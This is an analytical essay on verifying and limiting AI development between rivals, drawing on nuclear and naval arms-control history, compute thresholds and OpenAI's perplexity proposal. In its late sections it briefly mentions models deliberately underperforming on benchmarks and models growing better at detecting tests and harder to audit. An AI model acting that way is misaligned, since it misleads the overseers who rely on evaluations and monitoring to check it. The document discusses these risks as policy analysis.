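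*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that America's advantage in computing power should by itself give it a lead of about 13 months, but that copying through distillation removes roughly half of it. If this is right, stopping distillation could roughly double the current lead. The estimate is uncertain because it attributes to distillation a difference that better algorithms might also explain. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress comes from copying, and China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

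Tighter American controls on chips already seem to be having an effect. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia until the rules changed, and Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, reportedly postponed releases as a result. But the restrictions also give Chinese developers a reason to do without American technology. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. The German broadcaster DW links the restrictions to Chinese companies' preference for cheap open models built on "good enough" technology. If so, controls that lengthen the lead over China's best developers may also give more people access to models only slightly behind them.

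Qian raises a different objection. On a visit to Washington, she asked people who wanted a longer lead how far ahead the United States would need to be to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that this has more to do with anxiety about China than with measurements. People cite China's electricity supply, data and researchers as signs that it is about to catch up, even though a shortage of advanced chips limits what it can do with them. If no lead ever feels long enough, export controls will give the United States more time without leading it to use any of that time for safety.

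### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

States faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep the nuclear weapons they already had, while the other parties promised not to acquire any. In return, those parties were promised access to civilian nuclear technology and eventual disarmament by the nuclear powers.

Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely thought to have them but has never confirmed it. The treaty also allows a party to leave on three months' notice. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

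No country has tested its first nuclear weapon while belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This record is consistent with excellent compliance, but it would look the same if the treaty had no effect and the countries that wanted the bomb stayed out or left. Similarly, in the unilateralist's curse, the actors most optimistic about an action are the ones who take it.

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. In a preliminary draft of *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) write that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason. But Kennedy was describing a danger he hoped to avert, so his figure is a poor guide to what would have happened without a treaty. Stronger evidence is that so few of the roughly 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons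 have done so, although some of the others had the protection of a nuclear ally and less need for their own weapons.

Scholars also disagree about the bargain. Dane Swango argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it was not committed to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons and was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside. Stafford and Trager reply that the countries being asked to give up the bomb insisted on such help. The first American and Soviet draft dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons, but the two superpowers added articles on sharing civilian technology before the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require countries to join non-proliferation agreements before receiving help, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that this persuaded some to join.

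The help may have undermined the treaty's purpose. Several studies have found that countries that receive civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. One of them, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that countries that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme. Some of that difference may reflect which countries were willing to sign.

If the danger grows with the number of nuclear states, a treaty that keeps most countries from becoming one achieves a great deal, even with four nuclear states outside it. For South Korea, though, North Korea's decision to build nuclear weapons matters far more than the restraint of a hundred distant countries. Outsiders could be an even greater problem in AI, because a developer that publishes a powerful model gives it to everyone, which a country does not do by building a bomb.

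### Technology in exchange for restraint

Stafford and Trager propose a similar bargain for AI, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps countries run them safely. In their model, two states research AI, and one is ahead. Each discovery brings immediate benefits and may produce transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gains in every later period, and the loser is harmed. Research also causes occasional accidents that harm both states.

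The two states can avoid a race if the laggard stops its research and the leader shares an older discovery whenever it makes a new one. The gap between them stays the same, so the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, while the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology. There are also fewer accidents, because only one state is experimenting. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

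Whether the leader and the laggard agree depends on how far apart they are. In one of the paper's examples, each period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of leading to transformative AI. If the leader is two discoveries ahead, both prefer the deal. If it is only one ahead, the laggard keeps racing because it has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader. If it is three or more ahead, the leader keeps its discoveries to itself because it is confident enough of winning. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In other cases, where the immediate benefits of research are smaller, a large gap is enough to prevent a race, because a laggard with almost no chance of winning gives up or accepts a deal.

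Export controls therefore make the leader's technology more valuable as a reward in such a bargain, since the laggard can't easily get it elsewhere. But if they widened the gap in this example from two discoveries to three, the leader would no longer want to share. Nobody knows how many of the model's discoveries correspond to a lead of six to nine months, so we can't use the model to judge whether the gap between the United States and China is the right size for a bargain.

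Higher stakes can make this deal easier to reach, unlike in the coalition of ten actors. With a gap of two, the leader shares if losing would lower its payoff by 4 per period, but not if losing would lower it by 1, because it then has less to fear from a race.

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stop, which works in some versions of the model but not in others. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until it is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing while it can still catch up, and the leader, expecting that, never pays. Shared technology, by contrast, keeps the laggard close enough to threaten the leader if the leader breaks its promise.

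Sharing discoveries is dangerous for the leader because the laggard can still resume the race, and the shared discoveries will have helped it keep up. Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear energy, where a country with a power reactor still needs to obtain weapons-grade material and build a bomb. Stafford and Trager note that much of the risk comes from large-scale cheating, which would probably be visible, and that the deal can sometimes hold even if the leader cannot monitor the laggard's research at all. In other cases the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader would refuse to share.

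The model also leaves out war and sabotage, but a laggard certain to lose the race under the deal may prefer to attack, for the reason Katzke and Futerman give. The leader still builds transformative AI, so the deal does not address the concerns of people who fear that system whoever controls it.

A leader could limit the danger of arming its rival by letting it use advanced models over the internet without revealing how they work. But a rival that gave up its own research for this access would fall behind, just as it would if it took money instead, and the leader could eventually cut off the access.

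## Verification between rivals

Nearly every arrangement so far depends on the parties finding out when one of them breaks its promise. Verification, which is how they check each other's compliance, can deter cheating without catching every violation, but it has to catch more of them as the gains from cheating grow.

### How much detection is enough

Suppose that, compared with keeping the agreement, a party that cheats gains G if nobody finds out and loses L if somebody does. If the chance of detection is d, cheating brings (1 − d)G − dL on average. It doesn't pay when

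d ≥ G/(G + L)

If G is 4 and L is 6, inspectors need at least a 40% chance of catching a violation. If G rises to 14 while L stays the same, they need 70%. They need 90% when G is 54 and 99% when it is 594. A heavier penalty would lower these figures, but a state that has secretly gained a decisive military lead may be impossible to punish.

Looser limits can reduce what a state gains by cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a treaty allowing a state a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowing it none. A few secret bombs change little for a state that already has a hundred.

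Detection also has to lead to punishment. If the other parties act on only half the violations they find, inspectors in the first example need to catch 80% instead of 40%. If they act on fewer than 40%, even perfect inspection won't deter cheating. According to an occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, the US government is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the arms control process.

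Inspectors also need enough time. If they have a 20% chance each year of finding a secret project, they have a 49% chance of finding one that takes three years, but only a 20% chance of finding one that takes a year. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden capabilities similarly depends on whether the cheater succeeds before anyone notices.

In a stag hunt, the gain from cheating (G) is zero or negative for a party that expects its rivals to comply, so inspections only need to reassure each party that the others are complying.

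### When inspection reveals too much

States don't admit as many inspectors as their rivals ask for, even though inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to check that a base has no banned missiles may also reveal how to attack the base.

Coe and Vaynman model a state that could arm itself and a rival that wants to prevent this. The first state can admit inspectors, or it can stay closed and leave its rival to rely on spies and satellites. Inspection has to be thorough enough to deter the first state from arming in secret, but it must not reveal so much that the rival would do better by attacking, or by arming against the weaknesses it finds, than by keeping the deal. They call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

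An example with invented numbers shows when both conditions can hold. Let a be the share of a country's sites that inspectors may visit, and assume it is also their chance of detecting a violation. If G is 4 and L is 6, a must be at least 0.4. Suppose the inspecting state would lose 6 by ending the deal, but the information from its inspections would be worth 10a to it in a war. It then keeps the deal only if a is at most 0.6, so both states can accept any value of a between 0.4 and 0.6.

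This middle range disappears if the inspected state keeps its most important secrets at the same sites, so that the information is worth 20a. The inspecting state then keeps the deal only if a is at most 0.3, which is too little access to deter cheating. A larger prize can also eliminate the range. If G is 14, inspectors need access of 0.7, which is above the ceiling of 0.6 in the original example.

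Satellites can restore the range of workable access levels. If they detect a quarter of all violations and inspectors with access a find a share a of the rest, the chance of detection is 0.25 + 0.75a. With G at 4, access of 0.2 is then enough, which is below the ceiling of 0.3 even when the sites are full of secrets.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of a violation immediately and be no worse off than if the two had never made a deal. But they assume in their model that inspectors never raise false alarms, and they acknowledge that frequent ones would make deals harder to sustain.

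Inspections are most likely to detect violations without exposing too many other secrets when the weapons are large, slow to build and easy to tell apart from civilian goods, and when few other secrets are located near them. Open societies have an advantage because outsiders already know much of what inspectors would see. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state complied, but both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret.

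### Warships, palaces and missile factories

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track it without inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed militarily weaker. Britain resisted them, partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had fallen, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

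Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off contributed to war with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. But Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so it may have had more than one reason to keep inspectors out.

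The Cold War is a closer comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on an arms freeze in 1964, but reached a similar agreement a few years later in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without its permission.

Intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to count because they could move at night. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own factories. In the second round of talks, American negotiators proposed permanent access to only one production site. They also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. These proposals led to the Intermediate-Range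 Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

These cases fit the theory well, though much of the evidence comes from officials' statements about the risk, which they may have exaggerated. Soviet political leaders eventually decided that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country's military power. The trade-off can therefore prevent a deal even when inspections would do little real harm.

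### Two kinds of Soviet promise

The Soviet Union also joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government secretly expanded its programme after signing. Much of the work took place in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected otherwise, but learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989.

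The parties later spent years negotiating a system of inspections. In 2001, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Equipment for making vaccines can also produce weapons, and a small laboratory may be enough, so inspectors would need very broad access to learn much. At least in Washington's view, no level of access would reliably reveal violations while still protecting secrets.

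Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991, under each other's supervision. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 applied on-site inspection to long-range weapons, and New START continued this from 2011. Under New START, each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

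In the late 1980s, the Soviet government was destroying missiles in front of American inspectors while hiding a huge biological weapons programme. Its general attitude to treaties cannot explain the difference. But this doesn't prove that inspections made it comply with the INF Treaty, because missiles are much easier to find than germs, and Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want fewer missiles.

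*Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal, 2020) argues that verified agreements probably kept the American–Soviet arms race from getting worse. But verification could not preserve an agreement once a party no longer wanted to comply. The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. After five years of fruitless complaints, the United States left the treaty.

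New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years. According to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, some American experts had wanted a shorter extension, to press Russia for talks on weapons outside the treaty. Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

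New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding limit. A few months earlier, President Putin had offered to observe its numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer would not have restored inspections. Satellite images can be used to count silos and submarines, but they don't show how many warheads a missile carries.

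### What an AI agreement could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides AI verification into checking what a country declares and searching for what it doesn't. Inspectors would confirm that a developer trained its declared models as it claimed and that those models meet the agreed rules. They would also look for undeclared data centres and for undeclared work in known ones.

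| Method | What it would show | What it would miss | Maturity | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity records | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | In use | Few |
| Chip registers and factory oversight | Where new chips go | Chips already sold or smuggled | Feasible, but no international system exists | Customers and production volumes |
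| Power sensors | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Training that the sensor has learned to treat as normal | Laboratory tests | Timing and amount of computing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Sites without taps | Designs | Models and data, if the device leaks |
| Rerunning samples of declared training | Whether a training record is genuine | Work the operator didn't declare | Partly developed | Code, data and models |
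| Guarantees built into chips | What each chip has done | Older chips and successful tampering | Research | Possibly everything, if the chip has a backdoor |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Violations of any kind, including conduct inside companies | Secrets known to a few loyal people | Available now | Whatever employees know |
| Inspectors inside data centres and companies | Equipment, records and safety tests | Sites and projects they don't know about | Available now | Potentially the most |

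### Finding the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before other forms of verification do. They measure a site's size in H100s, Nvidia chips commonly used as a unit of AI computing power.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection limit on this single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

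A site of that size could still perform about 10²⁵ operations a month, with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed. The strictest of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which the site would exceed in three days. Two others set the limit at 10²⁷, which it would take almost eight years to reach. Satellites might therefore be enough to enforce a loose limit but not a strict one.

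More efficient training makes the search harder. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every two to three months, as MIRI estimates, a project that takes 100,000 chips today will take only 10,000 in about seven to ten months, and the inspectors will be looking for a site a tenth of the size.

Sales records help account for chips that satellites cannot find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips, if someone could gather them in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though they think a site near the upper end of that range would be difficult to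 conceal.

Tracking new chips is more promising. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. Inspectors could follow every new chip from these few factories to a registered data centre. They would learn about companies' customers and production but wouldn't need to see any AI models.

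### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what they are being used for. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering requests. He then tested whether a program could detect activity that didn't match those recordings. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training, including training he had disguised in five ways.

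Kimpson's program needs no examples of cheating, which matters because inspectors can't predict every disguise. Earlier programs that had learned to recognise training from examples caught as little as 43% of it when the operator used an unfamiliar method. But Kimpson's program depends on recordings of permitted work alone. If the operator secretly runs training while inspectors are making them, the program may later treat training as normal and raise no alarm.

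False alarms could also be a problem. There was one in almost nine hours of permitted work on a single chip running a small model. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips or ignore brief signals. Kimpson did not test an operator that adjusts its methods in response to the program.

Inspectors can learn from a sensor that a chip is training something, but not what it is training. They could learn more from a network tap that records the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would record this traffic for later checks in a form both sides could trust.

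Inspectors could also ask a developer for a record of its training and repeat small parts of that training on computers that both sides have secured. If they get the same results, the record is more likely to be genuine. Baker and colleagues warn that researchers still need ways to detect data and code that a developer has designed to pass such a test.

Inspectors can't detect undeclared work by repeating declared work, so they would also compare the data centre's declared total with its estimated capacity. Suppose a centre has 100,000 chips and the declared work accounts for 95% of that capacity. The missing 5% could be due to inefficiency, an error in the estimate or a secret project using 5,000 chips. In a larger data centre, the same percentage error could hide a larger project.

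### Building the rules into the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would seal a second processor in a tamper-proof case with an AI chip to monitor the chip's work. The processor could prove to outsiders that the chip had followed the rules without showing them the model, or it could block prohibited work.

Each country would need to be sure that its rival had not hidden a backdoor in the design. This concern is plausible, since observers have long suspected America's National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their results differ. Each bloc could also build the protective case around the other's chips, since neither wants its rival to be able to open the case.

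Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone has sabotaged 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 100 sabotaged devices, it is below 10%. Secretly training a large model would require many compromised chips, but stealing a trained model may require only one, and the chance that the sample includes it is 0.1%. Sampling is therefore much better at deterring large-scale cheating than theft.

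Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. He knows of no working prototype for counting a chip's operations in a way its owner cannot falsify. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take between eighteen months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, more factories may be making chips, which would make chip production harder to control.

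### What people could reveal

Hardware can help prove that a company ran a required safety test on a particular model, but it can't show whether the test was good or whether managers ignored the result. To find that out, inspectors would need documents, interviews or the kind of regular access to the company that Amodei's embedded evaluators would have.

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work need no new technology, but their effectiveness is hard to predict. The Soviet Union kept the scale of its biological weapons programme secret for more than fifteen years, even though the programme had thousands of employees. Coe and Vaynman report that parts of Iraq's weapons programmes came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. A small AI project would have fewer people who might talk.

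Baker and colleagues recommend combining methods because each has different weaknesses. They describe six largely independent layers: security features on chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, all six together would have an 88% chance. But a secret site outside the chip register might escape the first three layers at once. The other three would have a 66% chance of finding it, or less if the secrecy also made them less effective.

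### Whether Washington and Beijing would accept it

Many of the best technical methods for verification are not yet feasible, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often replace them. Relying on inspections makes an agreement possible sooner if governments want one badly enough, but it also worsens the trade-off between transparency and security, because today's methods expose more than the ones researchers hope to build.

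Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about the trade-off for superintelligence. They expect that building it would require enormous data centres, which satellites can easily see and which look unlike most civilian AI facilities. States could protect other secrets by keeping the computers that train such systems away from those that run military AI. Because they regard the race as a stag hunt, Katzke and Futerman think verification could build enough trust even if it were far from perfect. They see a lack of political will as a greater obstacle than technology.

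Their argument is strongest for projects at the current frontier. They acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. If AI competition is instead a prisoner's dilemma with a very large prize, the inspection condition is much harder to meet, and a hidden site of 10,000 chips might be enough to defeat the agreement.

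Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, considers enforceable AI agreements currently "politically untenable" for both the United States and China. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that it prefers to shield them from any regulation. It also argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes.

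Better technology could answer part of the Chinese objection. A power sensor needs no access to the model, and a sealed processor might prove compliance without revealing the model. The American objection is harder to address with technology, because a government that doesn't want limits gains little from better ways to check them. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the choice of inspection matters only if both governments already prefer a deal to the race.

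Chatham House thinks that serious cooperation may come only after a crisis, when the danger of doing nothing is obvious. Governments would then have to rely on whatever methods were ready. If work on the chips began only then, the estimate Ansari cites implies that they would not be in wide use for another five and a half to eight years. In the meantime, inspectors would need the kind of access to data centres and companies that China is least willing to give.

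## Limits on one measure and competition on the others

Because checking compliance is hard, negotiators tend to limit things that inspectors can count, such as warships or chips. The parties then compete in whatever the agreement doesn't limit. A limit achieves less when the parties can easily reach the same goal another way.

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every possible situation. The parties may not foresee a situation, or they may be unable to describe it precisely or prove to a court that it has occurred. In the theory that Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed in the 1980s, the owner of an asset decides how to use it whenever the contract doesn't specify. AI developers own or rent the chips and employ the researchers, so they would decide everything an agreement left open.

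*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. A school that pays teachers for their pupils' test scores may get better scores but less of what the tests miss, such as curiosity. This happens when preparing pupils for tests and encouraging their curiosity compete for the teacher's time and effort. A fixed salary may then serve the school better. A limit has the opposite effect to a bonus, pushing effort out of the measured activity and into the others.

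Suppose a developer does x units of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and y units of post-training, which teaches it to reason and carry out tasks. Each unit earns the developer 12, and the total cost is x²/2 + y²/2 + sxy. If s is positive, the two activities compete for the same chips and staff. The most profitable amount of post-training is

y = 12 − sx

With s at 0.5, a developer under no limit does 8 units each of pre-training and post-training. A limit of 4 on pre-training raises post-training to 10. If every unit is equally dangerous, the total danger falls from 16 to 14, half the reduction the negotiators might have expected. If a unit of post-training is three times as dangerous as a unit of pre-training, the total rises from 32 to 34, and a complete ban on pre-training would raise it to 36. A tighter limit increases the total danger whenever s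 times the danger of a unit of post-training exceeds the danger of a unit of pre-training.

But s could also be negative, for instance because a better pre-trained model gains more from post-training. The developer then does less of both when the agreement limits one.

### Battleships and cruisers

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were planning more battleships than they could comfortably afford. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and stopped nearly all construction of new ones for ten years. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

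US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had opened the conference by proposing that the three largest navies give up 66 ships, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. More than a million tons of this was still under construction or newly planned. The final treaty spared a few of the ships but followed most of his plan.

The treaty also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers. Most existing cruisers were much smaller, and all five navies soon began building cruisers up to the limit. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop them. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer and larger ones.

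The London Naval Treaty of 1930 finally capped heavy cruisers, those with guns above 6.1 inches, at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. It also limited light cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept these limits and built seven heavy cruisers each.

Japan had already used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, so it built large cruisers that qualified as light because their fifteen guns were 6.1-inch. It later replaced these with 8-inch guns. The treaty exempted most warships of up to 600 tons, and Japan squeezed much of a destroyer's armament onto torpedo boats small enough to qualify. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934.

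Navies could count a rival's cruisers but couldn't weigh them. Several Japanese heavy cruisers were about a tenth over the limit, partly because their builders had controlled the weight badly. Italy's Zara class was further over, and this was deliberate. The first American cruisers were about 900 tons under the limit because their designers had been so careful to respect it.

Many Japanese officers thought a fleet 60% the size of America's was too small to defend the country. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and walked out of new talks in London in January 1936. Britain, France and the United States agreed on limits for individual ships without Japan. The old limits on total tonnage expired at the end of 1936, and a year later Japan was building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, compared with the Washington limit of 35,000.

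The 59 heavy cruisers that the London treaty allowed or that France and Italy built came to less than 590,000 tons. Even if the Washington treaty had caused all this construction, the cruisers would have offset only a little over half the tonnage of the new capital ships in Hughes's plan. The real share was probably much smaller, since navies had to replace old cruisers anyway. However, this comparison leaves out light cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The saving is also uncertain, because money was short in all three countries in Hughes's plan and they might have cancelled some of the battleships without a treaty.

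Tonnage isn't a good measure of military power, however. The treaty let the United States and Japan each turn two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, and carriers proved more important than battleships in the Pacific War.

### How a compute limit loosens

Computing power is the closest thing AI has to tonnage. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a California law of 2025 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Neither law forbids larger models. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using such thresholds only to decide which models need closer scrutiny, with a way to update them as algorithms improve.

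If a treaty made the threshold a hard limit, developers would have more reason to look for better algorithms. If it covered only pre-training, they could also do more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Or they could increase inference, the computing a model does when it answers, by letting it work longer on each problem.

In January 2025 Amodei guessed that better algorithms were reducing the computing power needed for the same result by a factor of about four each year. MIRI's estimate that it halves every two to three months implies a factor of between 16 and 64 each year. The table shows how many times more computing power it would have taken to match the largest training run still permitted, using the methods available when the limit was set.

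| Time since the parties set the limit | Progress of 4× a year | 16× a year | 64× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2× | 4× | 8× |
| 1 year | 4× | 16× | 64× |
| 2 years | 16× | 256× | 4,096× |

To keep the limit as strict as it was at the start, the parties would have to lower it by 75% a year if Amodei's guess is right, or by 94% to 98% a year if MIRI's estimate is right. Within a few years, the lowered limit would apply to universities and small companies.

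MIRI's figure probably exaggerates how fast new capabilities would become achievable under a limit. It measures how little compute developers need to reproduce existing capabilities, often with larger models to learn from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the progress between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that save more compute at larger scales. A very low limit might therefore lose its effect more slowly than a higher one.

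### Scores, release dates and internal use

An agreement could instead forbid models that score above a certain level on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. A developer could then improve abilities that the benchmark doesn't test, or train a model to do badly on the test without making it less capable elsewhere. Benchmarks also go out of date. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, points out in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that GPT-4 had largely mastered the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that the older models could do very little on modern ones.

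Limits on release dates leave developers free to keep building. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count longer testing before release as pacing, because capabilities grow just as fast inside the company. The developer can also use the unreleased model in its own research. Unlike other limits, though, a delay gives foreign rivals less to copy. ChinaTalk argues that if copying and similar shortcuts save Chinese developers six months, holding American models back for another six months might leave the American lead about where it was.

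An agreement could limit developers' internal use of new models to stop them from privately speeding up their research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes two such limits, a lag and a freeze. Under a lag, a company may use a model for AI research only once it is a certain number of months old. A freeze rules out models above a chosen capability. The company could respond by giving its human researchers more chips for experiments. It could also keep training models that it isn't yet allowed to use, and have them ready when the restriction ends.

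Developers have fewer ways around a limit on something that all capability work needs, such as computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's computing power used to improve capabilities, whether through pre-training, post-training or experiments. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving themselves) by a year.

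The cap makes it necessary to define capabilities research, which is difficult. Some safety research makes models more capable, and a company can train new models on its conversations with customers. Larsen and Dean would therefore count any work that improves capabilities toward the cap, including the part of customer service that feeds into training, but they admit that many cases are borderline. On the proposal's website, they say that their basic accounting method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, though extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total computing power, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21% for capabilities research.

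### OpenAI's yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that limits on AI capability change over time, with safeguards in place before developers cross each threshold. They did not want development to stop. OpenAI's post also credits commercial competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. It suggests measuring capability with perplexity and other evaluations.

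Pachocki had made the case for perplexity eight days earlier. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predict each token from the ones before it. If p is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (sum of log p)

A lower score means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, using natural logarithms. The table lists the scores Pachocki published, mainly for predicting OpenAI's internal code, and converts each into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token.

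| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities he associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects important new abilities in the last range but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become harder to audit and better at noticing when someone is testing them. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. He did not say what number the first limit should be.

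He acknowledged four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Companies use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't reflect improvements made after pre-training. Finally, some of any text is unpredictable, so there is a lowest possible score, but nobody knows what it is. Near that floor, a tiny improvement in the score could mean a large gain in intelligence, so a limit that is slightly too loose could allow a much more intelligent model.

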